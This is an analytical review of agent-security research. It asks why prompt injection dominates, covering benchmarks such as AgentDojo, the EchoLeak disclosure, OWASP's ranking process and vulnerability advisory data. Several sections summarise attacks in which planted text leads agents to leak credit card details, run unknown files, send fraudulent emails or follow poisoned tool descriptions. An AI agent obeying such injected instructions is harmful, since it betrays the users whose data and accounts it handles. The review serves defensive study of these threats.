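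The user's request affected whether an attack succeeded more than the attacker's instruction did. Attacks worked better in fields where almost any text would be normal, such as a tweet, than in the name of a calendar event. In these tests, however, the attacker's instruction was the only text in its field. A real attacker could hide it inside a genuine-looking review, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledged they had not tested.

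### AgentDojo

Three months later, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on whole tasks. It used four mock environments with invented data, covering office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. The agent has to choose its own tools, and some tasks take as many as 18 tool calls. Every user task in an environment is paired with every attacker goal there, which gave the original version 629 security cases.

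The attacker controls marked places in emails, files, web pages and similar data where an outsider could plausibly write. The team made sure these included places the agent must read to do its job. Some versions of the attacker also know the user's name and which model the agent runs on.

Afterwards a program inspects the environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want a language model to judge the results, because a successful injection might take over the judge as well. They used three scores:

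- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The first two scores are necessary because an agent that never does anything would have a perfect security record.

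AgentDojo assumes that the user is honest and that the tools work as intended. A flaw in a real mail server, or in the program that runs a commercial agent, cannot affect the score. The original version also cleared the agent's context window between tasks, so it could not test an injected instruction designed to take effect in a later task better suited to the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this last limitation themselves.

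The original results are now dated. Every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. In the paper's introduction, the success rate of attacks against the best agents is under 25%, but in its detailed tests of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, the rate is 47.7% when the attacker knew the names of both the user and the model. A wrong guess at either name cut the rate to about 23%. In the Slack environment, where the attacker wrote a large part of what the agent read, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two.

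More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent rather than secure. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from WASP, a later benchmark for web agents. Simple injections diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers achieved their full goal in no more than 17%.

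Researchers still use AgentDojo, although it has changed since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. It also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, which helps show whether an attack failed because its goal was too difficult for the agent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports substantial differences in behavior among 13 models from six providers.

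A current model's score is not directly comparable to the 2024 figures, because it depends as much on the attack as on the model. By 2025, one automated search for effective injections had reached 71% on AgentDojo, according to Shahriar and colleagues, well above what the original fixed message had achieved against GPT-4o. A low score against an old message is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

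### EchoLeak

People had found indirect prompt injection in real products before 2025. Zhan and colleagues cite attacks on ChatGPT plugins that inserted phishing links, leaked conversations or stole code. The best-known case in a major business product was EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later led Copilot to leak internal information, even if the employee clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

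EchoLeak closely resembled the scenario that Greshake and colleagues had tried on a mock assistant two years earlier. It showed that the kind of attacker assumed in the benchmarks could threaten a widely used product, even one whose maker knew about prompt injection. But security researchers found it, so it is not evidence that criminals were using such attacks. For the attack to work, the model had to follow the injected instructions, and the data had to get past ordinary web protections that should have stopped it from leaving.

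### What researchers assumed about access

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers collected up to 20 October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defenses. It describes a shift from white-box attacks on bare language models, in which the attacker can see inside the model, to black-box attacks on agents, in which the attacker sees only what the system does. Of the 37 attack papers, 9 assumed white-box access and 28 assumed black-box access, while 17 studied direct injection and 20 studied indirect injection.

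In most of these papers, the attacker wanted to change what the system did. By the review's count, this was the goal in 30 papers, while the goal was to steal information in four and to make the system unavailable in two.

The totals do not show when the change happened, so the evidence for a trend depends on how Wang and colleagues interpret the history of the papers. They searched for "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks" and excluded papers on jailbreaking and general agent safety. Their review is useful evidence of how prompt injection research has changed, but it cannot show what share of agent security research is about prompt injection.

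Black-box access can also give an attacker more information than the name suggests. In some of the papers, the attacker gets a score, or at least learns whether each attempt worked, and uses this to improve the next one. Someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant may never find out what happened. Fourteen of the 37 papers still used older methods that find effective text through automated optimization, and six of those used gradients.

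Wang and colleagues found another assumption in the benchmarks, including AgentDojo. The user's request fully specifies most tasks, so an agent that ignores every instruction in what it reads can look both secure and useful. That agent would fail a user who asked it to do whatever an email requested. Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of tasks that depend on what the agent finds while working.

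### The same attacker in late 2026

By 2026, research on agent security had what Shahriar and colleagues call "a single dominant threat model". The attacker is an outsider with no special privileges who uses channels the agent already reads to try to make it take an unauthorized action or leak data. Their survey covers 274 papers on agents and security, 86 of them about threats. Of the 77 threat papers that stated what access the attacker had, 51.9% described attackers who could only query the model, and another 27.3% described attackers who needed no access to it.

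The benchmarks are similarly concentrated. Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, but only four built specifically for agent security appeared in more than one paper. Two of these, AgentHarm and BrowserART, test whether agents will carry out harmful requests. The other two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, still introduces prompt injection by citing Greshake and colleagues and then InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

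Researchers still study attacks other than indirect injection. Of the attack papers that Shahriar and colleagues could classify, 56.8% used the user's request or the developer's instructions, the most common entry point. Their survey includes jailbreaks, which Wang and colleagues left out, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two reviews.

Other researchers have changed what the attacker can write. Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and read a description of each tool before using it. In the MCPTox benchmark, the attacker supplies a tool rather than an email or a web page, and puts hostile instructions in its description. These attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time. The WebInject attack targets agents that look at screenshots. It changes each pixel value of a web page by at most 16/255, and it succeeded more than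 96% of the time against five agents. Image research used the same kind of limit on changes to pixels, but here the attacker has a reason to keep the page looking normal.

Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that when several agents work together, an injected instruction can copy itself from one to the next, much as the hostile message spread between mock email assistants in 2023. The attacker is still an outsider who plants text, but the later victims receive it from an agent they trust. In 2025, He et al. assumed a stronger attacker, who could intercept and rewrite the messages between agents, much like the attacker Dolev and Yao placed on a network in 1983. The 2025 attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most of the arrangements tested.

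Only five of the papers that Shahriar and colleagues classified presented attacks on communication between agents, and none of the 25 benchmark papers in their survey tested for such attacks. When He and colleagues developed such an attack, they could not find a benchmark to compare it against.

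## Why did researchers and practitioners settle on prompt injection?

No published study appears to examine how agent-security researchers choose their problems, so any explanation has to rely on counts of papers, remarks by people who took part, and studies of neighboring groups.

The closest studies don't explain why people who work on agents would prefer one kind of attack. They are mostly about people who attack language models, for work or for fun. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) examined what these people do and why, when companies had hardly any formal teams for it. According to the summary in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), their main motives were curiosity, fun and concern, along with professional and social reasons. Some people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) became interested after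 seeing users get around a model's safeguards and share the conversations online, while others wanted to fill technical gaps or were responding to their organizations. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) interviewed 23 researchers about threat modeling itself, but those researchers study how people perceive and respond to threats to their own safety and privacy.

The preference also seems specific to agents. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers on language-model security, and found jailbreaking in 712 and prompt injection in 192. But *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agents and found 36 on prompt injection and 16 on jailbreaking. Only three covered code injection, and two covered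 escapes from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's code runs.

These counts are rough. Hossain and colleagues included "prompt injection" among their search terms, which probably raised its total. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also warns that literature searches miss talks at hacker conferences and vendors' advisories, where practitioners report much of their work. Still, a good explanation should account for why researchers and practitioners chose prompt injection over jailbreaking and over ordinary software flaws.

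### An unsolved problem

Perhaps researchers study prompt injection because it is serious and nobody can fix it. David C doubts that anyone ever will, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can normally repair such a program, but David C argues that if the program is a language model, they can only reduce the risk, and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

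Prompt injection is also hard to avoid. John Sotiropoulos helped write a 2023 list of risks for OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes guidance for software developers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, he explained that prompt injection was first on the list because developers will face it whatever model they use and however they use it.

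This is good evidence that the problem deserves attention, but jailbreaking is unsolved too, so this explanation doesn't fully account for why researchers chose prompt injection instead. It is probably a better explanation for why they chose prompt injection over ordinary software flaws. Engineers already know how to prevent SQL injection, for example, which leaves researchers less to discover.

### Cheap demonstrations

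Prompt injection is also easy to demonstrate. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how web agents responded to hostile Reddit posts that led to a website the team controlled. In all 10 trials of each attack, Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave up the user's credit card number, downloaded and ran an unknown file, and sent a fraudulent email from the user's account. When the team gave the agent the website's address directly instead of through Reddit, the credit card attack failed all 10 times. In a separate test, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers retrieved a planted document from a collection of more than 10,000 in all 100 trials.

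The attacks required no understanding of machine learning, though the team did have to build a convincing website for an invented product and register a domain name. The team made the product obscure so that real users would not come across it. The success rates apply only once the agent has reached the planted post, and they don't measure how often an ordinary user's agent would reach one. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and the agents are now old. The experiment is still convincing evidence that a small team could attack a commercial product with modest resources.

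Hossain and colleagues suspect that convenience shaped the literature more than risk did. Many attacks on a model's input require only paid access to the model, and researchers already had datasets and habits from earlier work on prompts. Demonstrating an escape from a sandbox requires a complete agent with realistic tools. Papers on flaws in an agent's actions also scored lower for reproducibility than papers on its inputs (3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9), although only four papers covered actions.

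Hossain and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of papers, without asking anyone. Their counts are partial evidence against it, since 39 of the 85 papers studied multi-agent systems, which take more effort to set up than a single prompt. The effort required may well explain why researchers neglected the software around the model, but not why they preferred prompt injection to jailbreaking, which anyone with a chat window can try.

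### A percentage to report

A test of prompt injection produces an attack success rate, which other researchers can then try to raise or lower. When someone finds a flaw in a login page, the vendor fixes it, and researchers have no comparable score to improve.

Benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo made the score easy to obtain. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of four aims and six techniques, and checked which of the 24 combinations six main benchmarks tested. InjecAgent and AgentDojo covered the same two, both involving instructions planted in outside content. HarmBench, a jailbreaking benchmark, covered four others, some only partly. None of the six benchmarks included attacks that make a service slow, expensive or unavailable, although published attacks had made models use up to 46 times as many tokens.

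The benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo give researchers who want to compare a new defense with an old one a practical reason to choose prompt injection. Both appeared in 2024, a year after Greshake and colleagues described the indirect attack, so they may have kept researchers on the subject but cannot have brought them to it. Reporting success rates doesn't distinguish prompt injection research either, since jailbreaking studies also report them.

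The rates are also less comparable than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue, mainly from jailbreaking studies, that researchers routinely compare rates that measure different things. They offer a medical analogy: nobody would judge a new treatment by setting its two-year survival rate against the three-year rate for the old one. Papers on attacks can make this mistake by counting attempts differently. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

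1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in k = 10 independent attempts is about 65%. One paper could report 10% and another 65% for the same attack on the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. The first condition requires a threat model that states what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the attacker's limits. Many studies begin with a set of prompts and a way of scoring the answers, and leave much of the threat model unstated.

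### Habits and analogies

Researchers may have brought this focus with them from adversarial machine learning, the field that studied small changes to images. Its methods carried over to language models. One of them, GCG, uses gradients to search for text that defeats a model's safeguards. Iyer and colleagues found it in 376 of the 932 papers they examined, under 29 different names. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that people's disciplinary backgrounds shaped their assumptions about how to test a model.

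Most of this influence, however, seems to have led to work on jailbreaking. Li and colleagues complained in 2025 that machine-learning security researchers were concentrating on jailbreaks of standalone models and largely overlooking agents. They also considered gradient methods impractical against most agents, because the attacker usually cannot see inside the model or query it enough times. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this kind of testing rarely defines the range of attacks as a probability distribution, a useful habit of the older field.

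The people who first described prompt injection drew on other parts of computer security, comparing it to SQL injection and to running a stranger's code. Adversarial machine learning may have influenced the later benchmarks more than the original idea. Tracing the careers of the people involved would be one way to find out, but nobody seems to have done so.

The comparison with SQL injection gave web developers a familiar category for a new problem. A headline from the security vendor ThreatDown, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, attributed the comparison to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C, who works there, later called the comparison dangerous. He had met many security professionals with web application experience who assumed the two problems were conceptually similar, and he worried that they would expect a similar remedy.

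SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better default settings, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. He doesn't think the remedy for SQL injection carries over to prompt injection, because language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries.

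His account is direct evidence that the comparison to SQL injection shaped how practitioners understood prompt injection, though it is one official's impression. The comparison may not have led anyone to study the problem, since a researcher who believed that prompt injection was just like SQL injection might have concluded that somebody had already solved it.

### Rewards and standards of evidence

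Hossain and colleagues counted 47 papers that mainly presented attacks or vulnerabilities and 12 that mainly presented defenses. They attribute this imbalance to incentives that favor new attacks over improved defenses. But Wang and colleagues counted slightly more papers on defenses than on attacks, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 51 attack methods and 60 defense methods in 128 papers. The ratio evidently depends on how reviewers select and classify papers. Even if journals and conferences favor attacks, that would not by itself favor prompt injection over other attacks.

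Companies have a clearer interest, because they can sell products that filter prompts. Steve Wilson, who started the OWASP list, said in remarks reposted by malware.news in 2024 that many of the companies interested in its second version were new AI-security startups. OWASP launched a sponsorship program with that version. This shows that vendors were involved, but not that they changed the ranking or anyone's research plans. There seems to be no published evidence on whether bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, steered people toward prompt injection.

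Complaints about attack papers are older than language models. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the arguments in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, as part of a wider critique of security research. They thought an attack was most valuable when it overturned a belief. For example, engineers assumed that keeping malicious code out of a program would prevent malicious behavior, until researchers showed that an attacker could string together pieces of the program's own code. An attack on something people already consider insecure teaches much less. By this standard, the first demonstrations of indirect prompt injection were important, and so is an attack that defeats a trusted defense, but another success against an agent everyone already considers vulnerable is not.

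Herley and van Oorschot also explain why a threat model can outlast the reasons for adopting it. No observation can establish that a system will never fail, so nobody can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary for security, or an assumption that attackers can do a certain thing. Their main example is the rule that passwords must contain capitals, digits and special characters. Experts recommended it in 1978 on the reasonable assumption that users would choose more random passwords. Hardly anyone checked for three decades, and when researchers did, they found that the rule had not had the predicted effect.

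The assumption that attackers will plant text for agents to read is in the same position. It has much better support than the password rule had, because the attack has been shown to work, but a year without incidents would not refute it. Researchers could only learn that they had given this threat too much weight by comparing it with others.

Researchers may not welcome pressure to justify their assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot describe a workshop whose organizers spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. They had almost no success, because enforcing this would have meant rejecting too many papers to hold the workshop. Some researchers do check their assumptions voluntarily. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) collected common assumptions about security practice from 22 researchers, then tested them by interviewing practitioners.

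### From one draft to a standard

In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the software company Contrast Security, found little organized research on the security of language models. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and had ChatGPT summarize them, as he recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He then gave ChatGPT some examples from OWASP's list of ten risks to web applications and asked for a list in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

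OWASP approved the project that May. Nearly 500 people joined, and more than 125 of them contributed actively. According to OWASP, they brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 possible threats, and cut these to ten through several rounds of voting. (Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 45 proposals.) Smaller teams then worked on each entry and submitted it to public review, and prompt injection ranked first among the ten.

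A vote like this measures what a group of interested volunteers considers important. That was useful in 2023, when companies had only just begun to build these applications and could not have had long records of attacks. But a vote does not measure how often attackers use a method or how much damage they do, and it leaves out any threat that nobody has proposed. The hundreds of voters probably did not form their opinions independently, since many of them must have read the same small literature that Steve Wilson had given to ChatGPT.

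Contributors ranked the entries on OWASP's list by how critical they thought each one was, although Infosecurity Magazine describes OWASP's lists as covering the "most common" security issues in a field. The list also covers risks to all language-model applications, including simple chatbots. Sotiropoulos said that insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications that use plugins. Agents use tools by definition, so a list made for agents alone might have put the design of their tools much higher.

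For the 2025 edition, the group voted again on the old entries and on new proposals. In its July 2024 newsletter, OWASP reported that prompt injection had very high priority, "as expected", and that agents were rising in importance. It also asked for data on which to base the new version. Prompt injection was still first when the list appeared that November, and OWASP said the process had involved brainstorming, voting and feedback from working professionals.

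Some of the other changes did reflect events. Supply-chain risks, such as tampered models and datasets, moved up the list. According to the security vendor Tripwire, Steve Wilson explained that these risks had been largely theoretical in 2023 but had since caused real disruption. Insecure plugin design lost its own entry. Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* says that parts of it moved into "excessive agency", an entry about applications that can do too much. This was a reasonable way to tidy the list, but it removed the heading most obviously concerned with the software that connects a model to its tools. OWASP (2026) announced a further edition in September 2026.

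Other organizations began to rely on the list almost immediately. The US Department of Health and Human Services referred to a draft in a July 2023 advisory, before the first full version was out. David C cited OWASP's first-place ranking when he introduced prompt injection to his readers in 2025. Neither had to repeat the vote or examine how it worked, and their readers may mistake the ranking for an official finding.

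OWASP's list has also affected how researchers measure their own field. Kim and colleagues, who describe earlier work on agents as "mainly prompt injection attacks", took some of their search terms from the risks OWASP named. They also searched for traditional security terms, such as "isolation" and "access control", which would have brought in other work. But a search based partly on OWASP's categories will tend to find papers that use them, and counting those papers can make OWASP's ranking look better supported than it is.

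## Do records of real flaws and incidents match the focus on prompt injection?

For its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published that August, the OWASP GenAI Security Project checked the practitioners' vote against records of real flaws and incidents. Steve Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project had never had enough data to do this in its three years of making the list. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and its classifiers sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The vote counted for about three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

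Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's 2026 list, although it would not have made the top ten on the records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, OWASP's term for false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the records, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that the vote and the records agreed most clearly on that risk.

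The weights alone may not explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the records, so its average would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure came second overall, and Invicti calls it the only entry on which the vote and the records fully agreed. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first overall. OWASP may have combined vote totals instead of ranks, which would give a landslide more weight than a narrow win. Invicti instead says OWASP kept prompt injection first mainly because it thought the records understated the risk.

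The records also mix flaws with harms. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, even if nobody has exploited them, while a harm database lists bad outcomes, even if there was no flaw to fix. A chatbot's false answer can go into a harm database but rarely belongs in a vulnerability database, because there is no code to patch. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) labeled 100 security advisories with OWASP's 2025 categories and put none under misinformation. Misinformation's high position in OWASP's records therefore probably comes from the harm database, and its lead over prompt injection may depend on how many records OWASP took from each source.

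Some collections define an incident even more broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real attacks, product flaws and researchers' demonstrations. It also has an entry for each kind of attack that two automated testing tools can try. A count from such a collection partly reflects what researchers choose to test.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP had a reason for trusting the vote over the records. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote, in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes. OWASP calls this a "defense effect". It is plausible, but a low count has several possible causes:

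recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public × share filed as prompt injection

Low counts alone don't establish the defense effect, which is the claim that few attempts succeed. Invicti nonetheless tells its readers that low counts mean "the defenses are working". Counts would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if victims didn't report attacks, or if databases filed the attacks under another name. Ten successful attacks could come from 1,000 attempts against strong defenses or from 20 attempts against weak ones, and the record would look the same.

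Defenses may not explain most of the gap. Much of OWASP's data came from vulnerability databases, which mainly record flaws that researchers find by testing. An attack that a company blocked would not have added an entry even if it had succeeded. Defenses would lower this part of the count only if they left researchers with fewer flaws to find.

Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This makes it harder to believe that defenses have already pushed the most feared attack out of the top ten. It does not rule out the defense effect, because a company can prevent harm even when an injection succeeds by limiting what the model can do.

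Companies also spend money on preventing data leaks and vetting the software they install. If spending makes prompt injection appear less often in the record, it should do the same for those risks, and OWASP would need to correct every entry before comparing them. The published accounts describe this correction only for prompt injection, which voters had already ranked first.

Better data could separate the defense effect from overestimation. The most useful would be logs of blocked and successful attacks from companies that run agents, along with the number of emails, pages and documents the agents read. Without that number, a rise in detections might only mean that more companies had started looking. Researchers could also compare similar agents with strong and weak defenses, or set up decoy agents and see who attacks them. Poorly defended agents should suffer many successful injections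 if the defense effect is real, but few if voters have overestimated the threat. People could also reread a random sample of the 6,639 records to look for injections that the classifiers had put in other categories.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw, a popular agent with weak defenses, allows a rough version of that comparison. It is an open-source personal agent that connects a language model to messaging apps, files, a browser and the command line of the user's computer. More than 200,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. It had no mature process for handling reports of flaws, and researchers filed 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day.

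Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw:

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks connections and passes requests between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms, such as Slack and Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
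| Command policy | Decides which commands can run without approval | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's requests to use files, the browser and other tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Separates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add instructions and code from third parties | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
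| Other parts | Include the operating system, the model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the channel advisories describe the same mistake. The operator of an OpenClaw agent lists the people who may give it orders. On several platforms, OpenClaw matched senders to this list by display name or username, as well as by permanent account number. A stranger could therefore take an approved name and give the agent orders. This attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because the agent already treats them as its user.

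The context-window advisories do involve injection. In one, OpenClaw put a Slack channel's description into the developer's instructions. In others, text from error logs, link names or folder names reached the model in a form it could treat as an instruction. Developers had thought of all these as information and had not considered what would happen if an attacker wrote them.

The 2.3% measures where the flaws were, not how an attacker would exploit them, so it doesn't show that prompt injection accounts for one OpenClaw attack in forty. Some flaws that let hostile text reach the model are in other rows of the table. Suwansathit and colleagues break down 35 channel advisories from February, 12 of which involved channels that leaked credentials or accepted injected content. If the proportion was the same in April, about 41 of the 119 channel advisories would be of this kind. Adding those 41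 to the advisories for the context window, skills, the model provider and messages between agents gives 83, or about 18% of the total. This is a generous count, since some of the 12 were only leaks and some of the skill advisories were ordinary software flaws.

Many more flaws might be useful to someone who had already injected an instruction. The command policy, tool dispatch and the container all limit what the agent can do, and an outsider who can only write text would often have to take over the model before reaching them. Flaws in these three parts account for another 185 advisories, which would bring the total to 268, or 57%. Some of these flaws wouldn't need a manipulated model, so 57% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

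These percentages measure different things about the same advisories, and none of them measures how often attackers use prompt injection. Most advisories report a flaw that somebody found, not an attack.

Suwansathit and colleagues also describe three gateway and command-execution flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together could let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. The attack starts when the model requests a tool in a way that helps the attacker, and prompt injection is an obvious way to cause such a request. Even if an attacker used prompt injection, the advisories would still list three flaws in ordinary code and none in the context window. Fixing the code would stop this attack even if the model remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

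The table does show that a perfect defense against prompt injection would have left OpenClaw with serious vulnerabilities. In the February breakdown, 23 of the 35 channel advisories concerned who had sent a message or whether a request really came from the messaging platform. The gateway alone had 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories, including many that did not involve persuading a model. A study that assumed attackers only plant text for the agent to read would have missed a large share of these flaws.

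OpenClaw is also modest evidence against the defense effect as a general explanation. Few advisories involved its context window, even though OpenClaw's defenses were poor. For example, it relied on its container software's default settings to isolate the agent. The low number probably has more to do with how people report and classify flaws.

Advisory counts also give more weight to mistakes that developers can repeat. OpenClaw had separate code for each messaging platform, and the mistake about names produced 13 advisories by itself in the February set. Language models' tendency to follow instructions in data affects every channel, but it isn't a flaw in OpenClaw's code, so nobody can file an OpenClaw advisory for it. Researchers can only report particular places where the code let hostile text through.

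The shares also depend on where researchers look. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy had the largest share, 24.2%. By April it was third, behind the gateway and the message channels. OpenClaw is one young project that attracted unusual attention, and its figures may not apply to a commercial agent with a large security team.

### The same flaw under different names

Studies of other agent software show how much prompt injection's share depends on what people count. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), Shen, Dai and colleagues examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 of the most popular agent applications on GitHub. They searched the public CVE database and the projects' advisories and discussion pages, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

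They sorted the vulnerabilities into 14 types. The most common were code injection (48 cases), path traversal (39), and faulty checks of identity or permission (35). In path traversal, an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. Prompt injection was not one of the types, so a reader who saw only that table might think there were no cases of it.

Shen and colleagues also recorded the cause of each vulnerability. The most common cause, with 52 cases, was that the application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it. Attackers commonly exploit this through prompt injection. For example, LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, had a feature that turned a user's question into a database command. A user could get the model to write a destructive command, and the program would run it. This flaw can correctly be labeled SQL injection, after its type, or prompt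 injection, after the method of attack.

Classified by cause, about 24% of the flaws in the sample are of a kind that attackers commonly exploit through prompt injection. Attackers could exploit a broader group of 82 flaws (37%) only through parts that ordinary applications lack, such as the model or the documents it retrieves. The remaining 139 (63%) did not require any of these parts. Shen and colleagues considered most of them well understood and concentrated on the rest.

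Their sample covers many projects, so it is probably better than OpenClaw for judging agent software in general. It is still biased, because all 50 applications were open source and popular, and Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's main aim was to take over the server. An attacker who wants to read a user's mail or influence what an agent buys may not need any of these flaws.

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model software. They drew 100 at random from the 260 whose software seemed relevant. Two people labeled each advisory with as many of OWASP's ten categories as applied, which made the overlap between labels easier to see. Supply chain appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Allowing for sampling error, the share for prompt injection in all 260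 was probably between 12% and 24%.

Of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection, 13 were also labeled as excessive agency, unsafe handling of the model's output, or both. In a typical case, hostile text influenced the model, the program failed to check what the model produced, and a tool ran it. If the annotators had been allowed only one label per advisory, the count for prompt injection could have fallen from 18 to 5 or fewer.

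This may be why prompt injection came third in their sample but outside the top ten in OWASP's records. The two studies also used different databases and slightly different editions of OWASP's categories, which could explain the difference. The published accounts of OWASP's method do not specify whether its classifiers could give a record more than one label.

Shifat and colleagues' supply-chain figure counts weaknesses in the libraries and connecting software that language-model products depend on. This is much broader than the usual meaning of a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with a package that others install. Many of the 44 weaknesses were familiar flaws such as command injection or a missing login check. The study is good evidence that ordinary flaws are common in this software, but it does not show that attackers tampered with 44 packages.

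### Evidence for the focus on prompt injection

OWASP published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped write it. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, said in the announcement that the list's guidance was "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations".

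In 2026 OWASP published version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, which links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on the list for agents. The 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats. The new one cites advisories, vendor notices or reported breaches for nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

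The link to six categories is a good argument for studying prompt injection, because a reliable remedy would reduce several risks at once, whereas fixing a login page secures only that page. But a link shows only that injection can lead to a certain kind of harm, not how often it does, and the same category may have several other causes.

The incidents in the article do not fully support its headline's claim that prompt injection drives most failures. In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, and uploaded two versions with a backdoor. Users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. In another case, a package for connecting agents to email went through fifteen harmless versions before its author added a line that sent data elsewhere. The article does not attribute either attack to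 prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP's review of incidents from the first quarter of 2026 also emphasized identity, supply chains and connecting software. OWASP traced many of the risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws, which are not traditional software bugs and may never appear in an advisory.

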